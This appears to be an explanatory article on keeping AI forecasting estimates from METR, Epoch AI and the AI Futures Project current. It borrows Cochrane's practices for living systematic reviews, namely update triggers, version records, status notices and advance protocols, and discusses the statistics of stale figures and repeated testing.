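# Keeping AI forecasting estimates up to date: update triggers, change logs and version history

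## Which AI forecasting numbers need upkeep

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and when they will reach some future level of ability. Much of it relies on figures from three organisations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much computation goes into training models and rates their abilities on a common scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of programming.

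All three change their published numbers, often several times a year. New models appear every few weeks, old tests become so easy that they no longer distinguish the newest models, and the producers improve their methods or find mistakes. A figure copied into a briefing in spring can therefore be out of date by autumn.

### Estimates, intervals, trends and forecasts

An estimate is a number that someone works out from partial evidence because nobody can look it up. For example, METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert about 4.9 hours. This figure comes from the METR data that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces.

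An interval is the range within which the true value plausibly lies. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the true figure could be little more than half the headline estimate or about double it. Intervals reflect only the sources of uncertainty included in their calculation. METR treats the human completion time of each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in those times included, which widened the intervals by 14%.

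A trend is a line or curve fitted to a series of estimates. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, based on a straight line fitted to 13 models that each held the record on release. Trends are sometimes less sensitive to errors than the estimates they are fitted to. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how long they take to double.

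A forecast is a statement about the future, ideally with a probability attached, and the simplest way to make one is to extend a trend. Epoch AI's line, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, gives 168.56 for the best model of 26 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.96 to 174.70. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, just inside the interval. The interval is nearly ten points wide, compared with about six and a half for Claude Fable 5, a model Epoch AI had already tested. It is wider because individual models scatter around the line.

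A forecast date can be a median or a mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. The two can be years apart because the event might come very late but cannot come before tomorrow, which gives the distribution a long tail on one side only. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

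### The quantities and who produces them

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives AI agents the same tasks. For each agent it then fits a curve of the probability of success against the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A stricter 80% version, always much shorter, comes from the same curve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page where these values appear, explains that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone, which is a common misreading, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of about two hours also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.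 On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The measure also becomes unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks behind it, as METR warns on the page. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

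Epoch AI's older product is its database of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. When developers don't publish the figure, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran, and labels the estimate by confidence. "Confident" records are accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 30. The true figure for a "Speculative" record of 10^24 operations could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below 10^23, a threshold that some regulatory frameworks use.

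The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. In mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Doing well on harder benchmarks raises a model's score more. Epoch AI sets two anchors by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. A score of 160 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores, such as GPT-5's 150. The anchors have no uncertainty interval because their values are fixed.

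The AI Futures Project forecasts the dates of milestones defined by what a company would choose to do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point where the company would rather fire its human researchers than have the best of them work without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the second milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They compare several calculations, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and then apply judgement. No measurement can confirm such a forecast until the date arrives, so until then readers can assess only the reasoning behind it.

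### Who uses them

Epoch AI lists policymakers and journalists among the users of its data and invites readers to compare the largest models with regulatory thresholds. METR (2025) says its work informs companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace as already above that threshold.

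Other forecasters also use these numbers heavily, which makes some estimates depend on others. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons as the basis for how much computing effort an Automated Coder would require, though they now prefer other methods. One calculation in the November forecast uses Epoch AI's index, and METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on the result. Figures that one producer takes from another are upstream inputs. When METR revises a number, a forecast built on it may need revising too, even if the forecasters' own views haven't changed.

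### One-off reports, reissued reports and living estimates

*AI 2027* is a one-off report, dated 3 April 2025, that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote to record what they thought then. Its numbers stay unchanged. A later note about medians links to newer forecasts, which is about as much upkeep as such a report usually gets.

Each issue of a periodically reissued report has its own date and figures, as with the AI Futures Project's 2026 updates. The project tentatively planned to publish these quarterly, circumstances permitting, and the August issue came late because of other publications. Old issues remain readable, so readers who know about the series can compare them, but someone who finds one issue through a search engine may not realise there is a later one.

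A living estimate is a published number that its producer commits to revising, under a stated procedure, as evidence or methods change. Epoch AI's compute database comes closest to this definition. An automated search looks for new models every week, staff add others by hand, major models should appear within two weeks of release, and there is an address for reporting mistakes. METR makes a weaker commitment. It intends to update its time-horizon page periodically, but warns that it has limited capacity and may skip some models. As of 6 October 2026, the latest entry in the page's log was dated 8 May.

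A one-off report goes out of date with no visible sign. A living estimate stays more current, but the number at the same web address can change between March and September, so a footnote that gives only the address may no longer support the claim it was cited for.

### Why a published number changes

There are four reasons, and each has a recent example.

- **New evidence.** Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.
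- **Changed method.** Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced the statistical machinery of Epoch AI's index with one that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.
- **Corrected error.** On 3 March 2026 METR logged the correction of a mistake in regularization, a penalty that restrains a fitted curve, which had affected its measurements.
- **Changed definition.** In June 2024 Epoch AI redefined the confidence labels in its compute database in terms of 90% intervals.

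The reason a number changed matters to anyone who has already quoted it. If it changed because of new evidence, the old value was reasonable when it was published, and citing it was fair. If it changed to correct an error, the old value was wrong from the start, and conclusions drawn from it may be wrong too. If the method or definition changed, the number may change even though the AI system has not, so comparing the old and new values is a mistake.

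In practice these reasons overlap. Epoch AI warns that a model's index score can shift slightly even when nobody has retested that model, because one calculation covers all models and benchmarks, and new results for some of them change the scores of others. A number that looks like a plain measurement can also depend on a choice of method. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) recomputed METR's horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. By this estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

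### Versions, vintages and silent revisions

A version is an identified, dated release of an estimate together with the method and data behind it. METR (2026) applied its original method to a larger set of tasks and named that release Time Horizon 1.1. Its page still offers the 1.0 values, which came from the smaller set in the first method paper. Without version numbers, two horizons for the same model would seem to contradict each other, because readers couldn't tell that they came from different tasks.

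Version labels work only if each label refers to one thing. "ECI score" can mean a score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index or on Anthropic's own edition, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

A vintage is the value that a series showed on a given past date, kept after later revisions. Economists use the word for old releases of figures such as national output. Epoch AI produced a vintage when it published its September trend, stating the date it took the index data and leaving that exact file available for download. Anyone can now check whether a score has changed since then, and by how much. A general warning that scores may shift is useful but doesn't allow that check.

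A silent revision is a change made with no notice and no surviving copy of the earlier version. A producer can make one without meaning to conceal anything, by updating a table in place without posting a notice or keeping the old copy. A reader who cited the earlier value then appears to have misquoted the source.

Epoch AI's old rule of thumb is that 5 points on the capabilities index correspond roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. That rule described the period when the index launched. If the index rises 14 points a year and horizons now double every 3.6 months, a doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points. The gap may be noise, or it may come from METR's longer tasks, the new statistical model behind the index, or a real change in how AI is improving, and the rule alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

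A reader who finds a number a year after publication should be able to learn at least which version it belongs to and when its producer last checked it. If the value has changed, the reader also needs the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. If the number is built on somebody else's, the reader needs the same information about that input. The reader should also be able to find out whether anyone still maintains the estimate, because a page left untouched for seven months can look the same whether the estimate is settled, neglected or abandoned.

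## How medicine keeps its evidence reviews current

Doctors and health officials rely on summaries of medical research, and these summaries go out of date much as AI estimates do. Someone who opens a five-year-old summary can't tell from the text whether later trials have overturned it. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such summaries, has worked on this problem since the 1990s. It has dropped two updating policies, and its current procedures are detailed enough to compare step by step with the upkeep of AI estimates.

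### Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

A systematic review summarizes all the studies on one question, following rules set in advance. Reviewers define the question by the patients, the treatment, the alternative to it and the outcomes that matter. They search research databases and registers of clinical trials, keep every study that meets their criteria, judge how far flaws in each one could have distorted its result, and then combine the findings. For example, Cochrane's review of vitamin C for preventing colds covers more than 29 trials and concludes that vitamin C has no important effect.

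Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies into one figure. In its simplest form, each study contributes an estimated effect y and a standard error s, which measures the typical size of the estimate's chance error. The study's weight is w = 1/s², so more precise studies count for more. The pooled effect is the weighted average, Σwy / Σw, and its standard error is 1/√Σw.

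Suppose a drug shortens an illness by 2 days in a small trial with a standard error of 1 day, and by 1 day in a larger trial with a standard error of half a day. Weighting each trial by the inverse of its squared standard error gives weights of 1 and 4, so the pooled effect is 6/5, or 1.2 days. If another trial as precise as the larger one then finds no effect, the pooled effect falls to 0.67 days. A review based on a search done before that trial appeared would still give 1.2 days, almost twice as much.

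Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, describe a review as a snapshot of what was known at its latest search. They also give examples where a change of method changed the conclusion. One Cochrane team, reviewing iron supplements and malaria, first reported no significant difference between iron and placebo. When they updated the review, they also rated the certainty of the evidence, and could then conclude with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

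### From updating everything to updating by priority

According to its guidance on living reviews (Cochrane, 2019), Cochrane originally planned a library of reviews that authors would update whenever new data appeared. That proved impossible, and it switched to updating every review every two years. By 2016 it had published more than 6,000 reviews and had just over 50 editorial teams, so a two-year cycle would mean about 3,000 updates a year, or 60 per team, even though a single review often takes more than a year to produce.

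Cochrane now updates its reviews according to need and priority. Editors and authors consider whether the question still matters to decision-makers, and whether new studies or methods would change the findings enough to justify the work. Since April 2025, authors who propose an update have first had to work through a set of guiding questions. Cochrane describes this as a better way to apply its existing policy, and accepts that it will sometimes mean postponing or dropping an update.

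If a policy leaves some reviews alone, readers need to know which ones and why. Cumpston and Chandler (2022), in *Chapter IV* of the *Cochrane Handbook*, the organisation's manual for authors, described a system that labelled each review as up to date, due for an update, or not due for one. The last label came with a reason, such as a newer treatment having replaced the old one, so readers could tell a settled review from a neglected one even if nobody had updated either for six years.

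In the next edition of the chapter, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) advise authors to publish an update even when their latest search finds no new studies. The findings stay the same, but readers learn that the authors have searched again.

### The living systematic review and its three conditions

On some questions, trials appear so quickly that even a high-priority review is out of date for much of its life. For such questions, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic review*, proposed reviews that are "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available". Cochrane adopted their definition and requires review teams to search every month, add important new evidence promptly under rules they set beforehand, and keep readers informed about the state of the review.

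Cochrane treats the living review as a way of updating a review, not a separate type, and the methods for judging and combining studies hardly change. A review can enter living mode and leave it later. A living review differs from one that is simply updated often because its authors commit in advance to how frequently they will search and when they will add what they find.

Elliott and colleagues set three conditions for starting one, and all of them must hold:

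- The question matters enough to people making decisions to justify the cost. Downloads and citations of an existing review give some indication, and Cochrane mentions disease outbreaks as a suitable subject.
- The existing evidence is uncertain. Reviewers usually judge this with GRADE, a standard system for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. If the rating is already "high", new studies are unlikely to change the conclusion.
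- New evidence is likely to appear and could change the conclusion. Authors can check this by looking for trials under way in the registers.

Authors often call a review living without showing that it meets these conditions. Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues, in *Compliance with existing standards*, examined all 23 living reviews that Cochrane had published by June 2022 and a random sample of 23 from elsewhere. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions, and none of the non-Cochrane reviews did. In a smaller sample from 2025 and early January 2026, four of five Cochrane reviews met them, as did one of five others. The researchers counted only what authors had stated explicitly, so some reviews may have met the conditions without saying so, but readers could not have known that from the reviews.

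### The working cycle

The cycle starts from a baseline, a complete, ordinary review based on a recent search. Each month after that, an information specialist runs the same searches on about the same date, covering at least three databases of research papers and two sources of trial registrations, and removes duplicates. Regulators' websites, conference proceedings and similar sources need checking only every three to six months. The authors screen the results and report the outcome to their editor before the next month's batch arrives.

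What happens next depends on what they found.

| Result of the month's search | What authors and editors do | Status that readers see |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | Record the search | Conclusions up to date, with the date of the last search |
| New evidence, unlikely to change the findings | Authors hold it for a later update and justify the delay; editors check their reasoning | Conclusions up to date, with the number of studies waiting |
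| New evidence, likely to change the findings | Authors start a full update and keep searching monthly | Update in preparation, with the month it is due |

Authors may hold evidence back only if their plan includes rules for doing so. Cochrane has set no numerical threshold for how big a change must be to require an update, so those rules rest largely on judgement. Authors who expect many studies can instead publish on a fixed schedule. The busiest of Cochrane's pilot reviews had a new version every four months. Authors on a schedule must also decide beforehand whether to skip a version when they have found nothing important.

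The status appears in a table headed "What's New", and Cochrane supplies sample wording for it. In one example, a review team is preparing a July update based on a search up to 27 April, which found three new studies. The team has kept searching and by 27 June has found two more, which it will leave for the update after July's. The July version will therefore be out of date when it appears, but readers will know by how much and what is missing. Editors move old notices to a history section instead of overwriting them, so anyone can look up the review's status in a given month.

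When the update is ready, it goes through peer review, often limited to the parts that have changed. Each new version gets its own DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, so a citation refers to one fixed text. This has a small drawback for authors, whose citations are spread over several versions, and in 2019 Cochrane was looking at ways to link them.

Once a year, the review team reconsiders its search terms, methods and membership, and whether the review should stay in living mode.

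The monthly interval is a convention. Teams in the pilot projects searched every one to three months, according to the evaluation *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, and in 2019 Cochrane said the minimum was still under discussion. A Cochrane training module now teaches authors to determine a minimum frequency, as Horrocks describes in *Cochrane Interactive Learning launches a new module on living systematic reviews*.

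Cochrane's own manual also has trouble staying current. In autumn 2026, Cochrane introduced its first *Handbook* chapter devoted to living reviews, according to its *News* page. The subject previously had a few pages in Chapter 22, and in their 2024 edition Cumpston and Flemyng refer readers to section 22.2.3 for it. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) have since rewritten Chapter 22 as a guide to a different method, so readers who follow the old reference now find advice on putting together a project team.

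### Writing the protocol first, and revising it openly

A protocol is a plan that authors publish before they start a review. For a living review, it covers the usual matters, such as which studies will qualify, and also how often the authors will search for new evidence, when they will add it, what they will do with obsolete information, and what would make them stop updating the review.

Seidler and colleagues explain that most reviewers begin after some trials have already reported, so what they know of the results can influence their choices, even unintentionally. They may start a review just after a striking trial, choose criteria that leave out awkward studies, pick the outcome on which a treatment looks best, or judge a trial more harshly because its result surprised them. Seidler and colleagues describe prospective meta-analysis, in which researchers choose the eligible trials and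 fix the methods before they know any of those trials' results. In one variant, researchers also use the expected flow of data to schedule the analysis for the earliest point at which the pooled result should be reliable. Another variant, called ALL-IN, combines this approach with living reviews by having trial teams share data continuously.

When a review's plan needs to change, the practical guide *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* recommends documenting the changes in a new version of the protocol before starting the next update. A change of method recorded afterwards could be a response to results the reviewers didn't like. If the question or general method changes substantially, Cochrane goes further and requires a new protocol.

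PRISMA is the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) added four items to it. Under the extension, authors should report the parameters of the living mode, changes to the methods, changes to the results, and who did what for each version. They should also keep a status notice for the period between versions.

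Keeping method changes separate from result changes is probably the most useful part for AI estimates, where the two often overlap. None of the four items is specific to drugs or patients. According to PRISMA, the extension is designed mainly for reviews of health treatments but also suits living reviews with other aims, and most of it applies to ordinary updates.

### When a recommendation depends on a review

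Clinical guidelines recommend treatments based on evidence reviews. Developers of a living guideline revise single recommendations as new evidence comes in, without waiting to reissue the whole document. *The Living Guidelines Handbook*, from the Australian Living Evidence Consortium, explains how to produce and publish living guidelines, with examples that include stroke and COVID-19.

A change in the review does not automatically change the recommendation. In the invented drug example, the pooled effect fell from 1.2 days to 0.67. A guideline panel might still recommend the drug if it is cheap and safe, but might withdraw the recommendation if it is expensive or has serious side effects. Someone has to reconsider the recommendation each time the review changes, so the panel needs to record which version of the review it used.

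The link between reviews and guidelines works best when the people at both ends plan it together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization saw that many groups were testing the same treatments on hospital patients. Seidler and colleagues report that it set up a working group to pool those trials prospectively, so that the results would be ready for its treatment guideline. Without such planning, reviews and guidelines can become disconnected. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked how current Cochrane's reviews were by comparing them with the Australian guideline team's own list of studies. Golob and colleagues found guideline citations for only 10 of the 46 living reviews in their main sample, although importance for decisions is one of the conditions for starting such a review.

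Anthropic's safety threshold and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, depend on AI estimates much as medical guidelines depend on evidence reviews. When an estimate is revised, somebody should look again at the threshold or forecast, as a guideline panel would, but the revision doesn't settle what they should conclude.

### Which procedures carry over to AI estimates

Cochrane tested its method for living reviews only on reviews of treatments, and cautioned that other kinds of medical review might need a different method. AI estimates differ from treatment reviews even more. But they meet the conditions for a living review better than most medical questions do, because companies and governments use them, their intervals are wide, and new models appear every few weeks.

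Fixed search dates would be easy to adopt for AI forecasting estimates. Epoch AI already searches automatically for new models to add to its compute database. For METR's time horizons, the equivalent of a monthly search would be a monthly check for new models that METR hasn't measured. There would be little to gain from checking more often, because growth within one month is hard to tell apart from measurement error. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest one grows by about 21% in a month. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about double the estimate, a gap equal to nearly four months of growth at that rate.

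For ordinary updates, Cochrane requires that the last literature search be no more than 12 months old at publication, and preferably no more than six. That would be far too loose for AI forecasting, where time horizons change threefold in six months and tenfold in 12.

Status notices would help readers a great deal, and each would take only a few minutes to write and require no new measurement. A notice modeled on Cochrane's could have explained the five-month gap in the log of METR's time-horizon page. It might have read, "Last checked 1 October. Four models have yet to be measured, and one may set a new record. The next release is due in November."

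The argument for writing a protocol first is as strong for AI as for medicine. An evaluator who refits a trend line just after an unusually good model appears will get a steeper line than one who refits on a date set in advance. An evaluator who knows how the leading models score can also unintentionally choose tasks or a curve that give a neater result. A protocol for a time-horizon series could name the developers whose models the evaluator will test, the delay after release, the tasks, and the method of fitting the trend. It would need frequent revision because tests become too easy, and a protocol that tied METR to its older tasks would have been worse than none. The advice to publish a new version of the protocol before each update allows for these revisions, provided the evaluator writes it before testing the next models.

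### Where the comparison with trials fails

Pooling trials works in medicine because they measure roughly the same thing. A drug that shortened an illness by a day in 2010 will probably do the same in 2026, so an old trial is still useful and each new one makes the pooled figure more precise. The ability of the best AI model, however, keeps changing. If the longest time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the average of four measurements made three months apart is about half the latest value, and adding older measurements lowers it further.

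Medical effects can also change. Garner and colleagues describe the review of steroids for women in premature labour, which researchers had thought so conclusive that no more trials were needed. In a large 2015 trial in low- and middle-income countries, promoting the treatment increased deaths among newborns. That change came after many years, when the treatment was tested in new settings, whereas in AI change every few months is normal.

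How well medical methods suit AI estimates depends on the kind of estimate. The time horizon of a single model is quite like a treatment effect measured in trials, because the model stays the same after release unless its developer changes it, and new evidence makes the figure more accurate. More data can also make a doubling time more precise if progress is steady, though it may not be, given the speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic. Medical methods are least suited to the figure people quote most, the ability of the best current model. For that figure, an updater should replace the old value and keep it on record as a vintage, without averaging the two.

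Independence is a harder problem. Different teams run medical trials in different hospitals, so many of their errors cancel out. If each of n equally precise trials has its own random error with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n, which shrinks as trials accumulate. If the trials also share an error with variance τ², the variance of the average is σ²/n + τ², which never falls below τ² however many trials there are. METR's series is closer to the second case, because METR gives every model the same tasks and compares them all with the same human completion times. ErnestScribbler thought those times could plausibly contain a systematic error, which testing another fifty models would not reduce.

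Medical reviews also divide the work. Trial teams produce the evidence, review authors assess it, and editors and peer reviewers check the assessment. METR writes or selects the tasks, runs the tests, fits the curve and publishes the result itself. Epoch AI is in a somewhat better position because its capabilities index draws on many benchmarks, though Epoch alone decides how to combine them. Outside reanalyses such as Fithian's come closest to a second team. They can show how much a result depends on the statistical model, but they mostly use the producer's data and inherit any errors in it.

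METR produces its own estimates and holds the data, so it could release Time Horizon 1.1 as a consistent new series. Medical reviewers often face harder version problems, because they can't rerun a trial from 1995 with better methods and depend on what dozens of trial teams chose to report.

On balance, there is a strong case for borrowing medicine's record-keeping and a weak one for borrowing its statistics. Search dates, status notices and advance plans are useful whether or not the quantity being estimated is stable, because they concern what the producer did and what the reader can find out. Golob and colleagues' results suggest some caution even about record-keeping. If medical researchers, who have detailed guidance, often call reviews "living" without showing that they meet the conditions, an AI organisation could easily do the same with a web page.

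Medicine's rules for when to stop updating a review apply least well to AI forecasting. A review team can leave living mode once the evidence is reasonably certain, which happens for many treatments. But as long as companies keep releasing better models, the question of how capable the best one is won't be settled this way, so whoever maintains the estimate will need another reason to stop.

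## Deciding when to update an estimate

A producer that rarely updates its estimates leaves people relying on wrong numbers, but if it responds to every piece of news, it wastes work and can mistake random variation for a trend. It therefore needs to know how quickly its estimates lose accuracy and decide in advance what will trigger a review.

### How quickly numbers go stale

Medical researchers have measured how long systematic reviews stay up to date. In *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) defined signs that a review needed updating and looked for them in 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. They repeated each review's meta-analysis with newer trials included. A review needed updating if a main result or a death rate gained or lost statistical significance (by convention, a result that chance alone would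 produce less than 5% of the time), or if the size of an effect changed by at least 50%. They also counted changes that a calculation would miss, such as new information about harm.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* reports signals for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time without one was 5.5 years. Cumpston and Flemyng point out that 7% were out of date on the day they came out, 15% within one year, and 23% within two years. The original study found no feature of a review that reliably predicted a signal within two years, so an editor couldn't pick out the short-lived reviews in advance and schedule them for earlier updates.

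Some systematic reviews are out of date soon after publication, partly because publication is slow. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median gap of eight months between the last search and publication among 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011.

For AI, the equivalent can be calculated from the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t days, so a figure that is t days old is too low by that factor. METR has published doubling times of 131 and 196 days for time horizons, depending on the period it fits. At those rates, a figure for the best available model becomes outdated as follows.

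| Age of the figure | Too low by, if D = 131 days | Too low by, if D = 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 8 months | 3.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 6.9 times | 3.6 times |

If an AI figure took eight months to publish, as a typical medical review does, it would be too low by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6 on the day it came out. The formula also gives the time it takes for a figure to be wrong by a chosen amount. Growth of 50%, the change that Shojania and colleagues counted as a signal, takes 0.585 × D days, which is 77 days at the faster rate and 115 at the slower.

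A reader can use the table to correct an old figure, but the result is a forecast that assumes growth has continued at the same rate. For a year-old figure, the corrections from the two doubling times differ almost twofold. The formula doesn't apply to the time horizon of one named model, or to the doubling time. If growth is steady, the best horizon rises sevenfold in a year while the doubling time stays at 131 days, so a producer that publishes both should expect to update the horizon much more often.

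### Questions to ask before an update

Garner and colleagues organised the decision to update a medical review as a series of questions. Most of them carry over to AI estimates.

An estimate needs updating only if its question still matters. In 2001 a Cochrane review compared two formulas of rehydration salts for children with diarrhoea, and it led the World Health Organization to recommend one of them. Once that formula was in use worldwide, there was no reason to update the review. Similarly, a ranking of AI models on a test doesn't need updating once all the leading models pass.

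*Do people use the estimate?* Citations and downloads are a weaker guide for AI estimates than for reviews, because one reader can matter more than thousands of others. For example, Anthropic's safety threshold depends on a measure of the pace of progress, so an error in that measure could affect what the company does even if nobody else looks at it.

If a review has vague criteria or unsuitable methods, the panel advises against updating it, and a new protocol may be better. METR's older tasks became unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, so testing more of the strongest models on them would have added little information. METR's longer tasks were closer to a fresh start than to an update.

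*Are there new methods, new studies or other new information?* New information can concern old studies. In one of the panel's examples, a long-term follow-up of a chemotherapy trial left the results almost unchanged but gave more detail about how the researchers had run the trial, and reviewers raised their rating of its risk of bias from "unknown" to "high" for several outcomes. Someone producing AI forecasts would face the same situation if a developer disclosed that a model had been trained on a benchmark's questions. The model's score would become suspect even though nobody had released or tested anything new.

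*Would an update change the findings, or how much readers trust them?* A trial of deworming treatment in two million children confirmed what a Cochrane review had already concluded. The review team updated the review anyway, because readers would have doubted it if it left out such a large trial. Readers would also doubt an AI trend line that omits the most discussed model of the season, even if adding the model would hardly move the line.

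Researchers have developed several formal tools for answering the last question. In the Ottawa method, reviewers search for papers related to a review's three largest and three newest trials, then check for numerical signals like those of Shojania and colleagues. The RAND method combines expert opinion with a short search of five major journals and the US drug regulator's website. Value-of-information analysis compares the health gain expected from an update with the days of work it would take. Researchers have done little independent testing of which tool works best and when, and Garner and colleagues concluded that "mechanical rules appear unworkable". Cumpston and Flemyng say there is no consensus on when to update a review.

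That conclusion is less discouraging for AI. Cochrane would need one rule to suit thousands of reviews on unrelated questions, while METR or Epoch AI needs a rule for a few series that it knows well. A rule can also require a producer to reconsider an estimate without dictating whether to change it, so the producer can still use the judgement that Garner and colleagues wanted to protect.

### Seven kinds of trigger

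An update trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the producer of an estimate to revise or re-examine it. The table gives an AI example of each main kind.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date in the calendar | The AI Futures Project's plan for quarterly forecasts | Causes work when nothing has happened, and misses sudden changes |
| A new data point | Epoch AI's aim of adding major models to its compute database within two weeks of release | Each point carries noise |
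| An estimate leaves its old interval | A new model scores above the range that Epoch AI's trend line predicts | Wide intervals hardly ever set it off |
| A new method | The Bayesian model that Barry introduced for Epoch AI's capabilities index | Moves numbers when no AI system has changed |
| A discovered error | The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 | Works only if somebody is checking |
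| A change in an upstream input | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which moved the AI Futures Project's forecast | Requires a record of which inputs went in |
| A user's need | A regulator, about to set a compute threshold, asks whether a "Speculative" record still holds | Most users never ask |

Fixed update schedules have worked poorly for medical reviews. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites studies in which only 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews changed the results and conclusions. Yet almost a quarter of the reviews that Shojania and colleagues studied needed updating within two years. A two-year cycle therefore led mostly to updates that changed little, and still came too late for many of the reviews that needed one.

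A fixed schedule works better for checking estimates than for revising them. Shojania and colleagues found that a narrow search picked up most of the important new trials and that reviewers had to screen only about 71 records per review. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme built on the same idea, in which staff checked 24 reviews between June 2011 and November 2012 and gave each a priority for updating. A producer of AI forecasting estimates could likewise check for new evidence each month and do the expensive work of testing models only when a check finds something.

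The interval trigger, which calls for an update when the new estimate falls outside the old 95% interval, reacts much less than people might expect. A revised estimate shares most of its data with the old one, so the two tend to be close. If W is the sum of the weights (1/s² for each result, as in a meta-analysis), the standard error of the change is √(1/W_old − 1/W_new). If new results add a quarter to the total weight, this is 0.45 times the standard error of the old estimate. Because a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, the change would have to be more than four times its own standard error to leave the interval. Chance will almost never cause that, and many real changes will be too small to do so. The trigger also favours vague estimates, because a producer with a wider interval has to revise less often.

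A better trigger is a new result that falls outside the range the old estimate predicted for it. Claude Fable 5.2's score was just inside Epoch AI's prediction interval, so it would not have triggered an update.

Producers can test a trigger on past data before they adopt it. Pattanittum, Laopaiboon and colleagues (2012) did this with Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews*. They reconstructed each meta-analysis as it had stood three years earlier, then checked which reviews each of five statistical methods would have flagged, given the data that followed. A producer of AI forecasts could do the same if it has kept earlier versions of its estimates.

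### Why repeated looks cause false conclusions

If a drug has no effect, a researcher who tests it once by the usual standard has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it does something (a type I error). Testing again whenever new trials arrive adds more chances to make that mistake. The chance of at least one false result is about 14% over five evenly spaced tests and about 19% over ten. These figures would be 23% and 40% if each test used separate data, but successive tests share data and so tend to agree. If the testing never stops, the chance approaches 100%.

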